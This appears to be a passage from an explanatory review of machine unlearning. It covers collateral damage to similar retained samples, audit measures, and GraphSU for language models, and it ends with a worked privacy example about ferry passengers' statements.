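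Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues measured this kind of harm on CIFAR-10. For each of their 5,000 forgotten images, they found the retained image of the same class whose internal features were closest. Some forgotten images shared a neighbour, so there were 4,575 distinct neighbours. Deleting just these along with the forgotten images would have removed 23.9% of the 40,000 training images instead of 12.5%.

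Their method scores each weight by its size multiplied by the gradient of the loss, once on the forget set and once on the retain set, and subtracts the second score from the first. A weight that scores 5 on the forget set and 4 on the retain set gets 1, while a weight that scores 3 and 0 gets 3, so the second is more likely to be reset. The method selects the highest-scoring neurons until they contain 30% of the weights, resets those weights to random values, and trains only those weights on the retain set.

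The retrained model classified all the retained images correctly. An earlier version of the method, which used only the forget-set scores, misclassified about 14 of the 4,575 neighbours (0.31%), and the new version misclassified about 2 (0.04%). The new version took just under three minutes, compared with 4 minutes 46 seconds for retraining.

Neither figure is evidence of much harm to neighbours. The earlier version did more damage to the retain set as a whole (0.49 points). Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the neighbours tend to be typical images with many lookalikes, and that a network easily relearns them from the rest of the retain set.

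Accuracy on similar images falls much more when the whole forget set comes from one class. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, deleted half of the couch training images from CIFAR-100. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | All test images | Deleted couches | Retained couches | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 72.1 | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
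| Influence unlearning | 71.5 | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
| Local teacher | 70.8 | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 |

Influence unlearning lowered the model's score by only 0.6 points on the full test set, but by 17.6 points on test couches. Gradient ascent made the model worse at couches in general, and it did about equally well on the deleted couches and the retained ones.

Dolgova and Stich prove that for gradient ascent in linear regression, the extra error on a retained sample grows roughly with the square of its overlap with the deleted one. If two retained samples have feature vectors of equal length and cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 with the deleted sample, the closer one has about nine times as much extra error.

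Dolgova and Stich's remedy is a local teacher, a small network trained on the retained images closest to the forget set. They use it to classify the deleted images, then train the main model to give the same answers. The local teacher classified 47.9% of the deleted couches correctly, compared with 47.4% for the retrained model. When they trained it on randomly chosen retained images instead, its accuracy was only 0.3%. The neighbours thus contain most of what a retrained model needs to classify the deleted images. Xu and colleagues would treat that knowledge as the target's surviving influence, while Dolgova and Stich use it to work out how a model should behave after correct unlearning.

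*What Should LLMs Forget* applies the same aim to language models. During unlearning, its method trains more often on the retained samples near the forget set, because the model's performance is most likely to drop on those samples.

### What equal accuracy can show

The retrained model correctly classified 86.32% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, only 0.41 points above its accuracy on test images. That difference is smaller than the standard error of about 0.6, so ordinary neighbours gave the forgotten images no measurable advantage.

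The neighbours may still have taught the model something about the forgotten images. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues chose the forget set at random, so test images should have equally close neighbours in the retain set. Any benefit would therefore apply to both groups and cancel out of the comparison. In the duplication attack, a gap could appear because only the removed copies had originals planted in the retain set. To measure what ordinary neighbours contribute, an experimenter would have to delete the 4,575 neighbours as well, retrain, and see how far accuracy on the forgotten images fell. Deleting the same number of random images in another run would show how much of the fall came from having less data.

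Average accuracy can also hide the exposure of a few people. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 forgotten images have near-copies in the retain set, and these help the retrained model classify all 50 correctly instead of about 43. Someone might be able to reconstruct all 50 images, yet accuracy on the forgotten images would rise by only 0.14 points, too little to notice.

Accuracy is a crude measure even for one image. With ten classes, a correct label conveys at most 3.3 bits of information, while a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 pixel values. Two models could give the same labels even if an auditor could reconstruct the picture from only one of them.

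In some cases, a model's internal layers would reveal more than its outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that removing the output unit for a class reduces accuracy on that class to zero without changing any hidden layer. They propose training a simple classifier on each layer to separate forgotten from retained samples, and comparing its success with the range found in several retrained models. A result above the range suggests that the developer hid the data instead of removing them, and one below it suggests excessive unlearning. The retrained models learn from the same neighbours, so what the neighbours reveal would not count against the developer.

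### Choosing which routes to suppress

Deleting every sample similar to the target removes too much, while protecting them all may leave the target recoverable. Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, look for the retained samples that help someone recover the deleted information. Suppose a company wants a model to forget that "Acme Corp plans to acquire BetaAI for $850 million". If another training sample puts Acme's largest investment of the year at about $850 million, that sample still reveals the price.

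Ideally, one would retrain the model without each retained sample in turn and measure how much harder the target became to recover. That would take too much compute, and it would also fail on the planted copies. Removing any one of five near-copies leaves the other four, so each would appear to contribute almost nothing.

GraphSU represents the training samples as points in a graph. The link between two samples is stronger when they share names, relations (such as "works at") or values, or when their meanings or gradients are similar. A score spreads along the links from the samples requested for deletion and weakens with each step, so samples with strong, short connections to the request score highest. GraphSU then unlearns the requested samples at full strength and up to 72 neighbours at a reduced strength that depends on their scores. The unlearning step lowers the probability of the sensitive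 words, makes the model's predictions at those words less certain, and usually pushes its hidden states away from their old values.

To measure leakage, the researchers asked for each deleted fact in several ways, such as a paraphrase, a sentence with a blank, or a question using another form of the person's name. They counted a reply as a leak if its sentence embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with that of the deleted answer. The table shows the percentage of replies that leaked when the request covered whole answers, using data from TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, and PISTOL, which contains interconnected facts.

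| Model and data | Requested samples only | GraphSU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, TOFU | 93.25 | 46.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium, PISTOL | 56.33 | 6.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TOFU | 93.67 | 13.33 |

Both columns use the same unlearning losses, so the difference comes from extending them to neighbours. Results were weaker when the request covered only part of an answer. On TOFU, GPT-2 Medium still leaked 81.67% of the time, and Llama 87.01%.

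GraphSU's 46-point improvement on TOFU also shrank to less than 14 points on new questions. Khan, Sarwar and colleagues had another model write questions to test GPT-2 Medium, without showing that other model the graph or the original question templates. When they combined several leak detectors, leakage was 75.68% after unlearning only the requested samples and 62.09% with GraphSU. With the original detector, it was 96.20% and 93.48%.

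The retained neighbours were also harmed. After GraphSU, their F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, was 32.77%, compared with 51.06% for distant retained samples. The neighbours scored slightly lower, at 31.79%, when only the requested samples were unlearned, so extending the method to neighbours didn't cause most of this damage. In another run, where a local model prepared the facts for the graph, F1 on retained answers fell from 72.55% to 30.27% after unlearning.

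For each request, selecting the neighbours takes about 26 seconds and updating the model takes six or seven minutes, but checking all the recovery questions takes over an hour. All these results come from a single training seed. Khan, Sarwar and colleagues also don't measure leakage from a model retrained without the requested samples, so they can't separate incomplete unlearning from what a model legitimately learns from the retained samples.

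### One request and three other people's statements

Suppose a language model's training data include statements from ferry passengers. Ana asks the developer to delete hers: "Ana Ruiz took the 8.40 ferry and saw a doctor for smoke inhalation at Hill Clinic." Three other people's statements remain:

- Ben: "I sat beside Ana Ruiz on the 8.40 ferry."
- Chloe: "Doctors at Hill Clinic found smoke inhalation in everyone from the 8.40 ferry."
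- Dev: "Dev Shah took the 7.10 ferry and saw a doctor for back pain at Hill Clinic."

Ben's and Chloe's statements together reveal Ana's medical condition. Dev's reveals nothing about her, but it looks the most like hers. It contains 11 of the 16 words in her statement, compared with eight for Chloe's and five for Ben's.

| Approach | What happens to Ana's information | Cost to the others | Cost to the developer |
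|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without Ana's statement | The model could still combine Ben's and Chloe's | None | A full training run |
| Delete the most similar statement too, and retrain | No change, because this removes Dev's | Dev's statement is lost | A search and a full training run |
| Delete the two most similar, and retrain | Chloe's statement goes, which breaks the connection | Dev's and Chloe's statements are lost | A search and a full training run |
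| Unlearn with noise and paraphrases | Direct answers should become rarer, but the connection may survive | Answers about other patients may suffer | Generating paraphrases and a short update |
| Protect the neighbours | At best, the same as retraining | Little, if it works | A short update |
| Suppress selected routes | Weaker connection, if the graph ranks Ben's or Chloe's highly | Partial damage to all three | Building the graph, a short update and a long check |

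The paraphrases in the fourth approach would all restate Ana's whole sentence. Neither Ben's nor Chloe's statement does that, so unlearning the paraphrases might not stop the model from combining those two statements. The fifth approach applies the image method's aim to text. It succeeds if the unlearned model agrees with a retrained model, so an answer that the model worked out from Ben's and Chloe's statements would not count as a failure.

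GraphSU could use Ana's name to link Ben's statement to hers, a connection that a comparison of wording would underrate. But its links to Ana's statement might have strengths of 0.8 for Dev's, 0.6 for Chloe's and 0.4 for Ben's. If the unlearning strength were proportional to these direct links, with a maximum of 0.35, Dev's statement, which reveals nothing, would get the strongest unlearning at 0.35, followed by Chloe's at 0.26 and Ben's at 0.18.

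Removing either of the two connecting facts would be enough to protect Ana. The developer could delete her name from Ben's statement, where it may count as her personal data anyway, and retrain. Ben's statement would be two words shorter, and Chloe's and Dev's would not change. But someone would first have to realise that Ben's statement matters, even though it is the least similar of the three.
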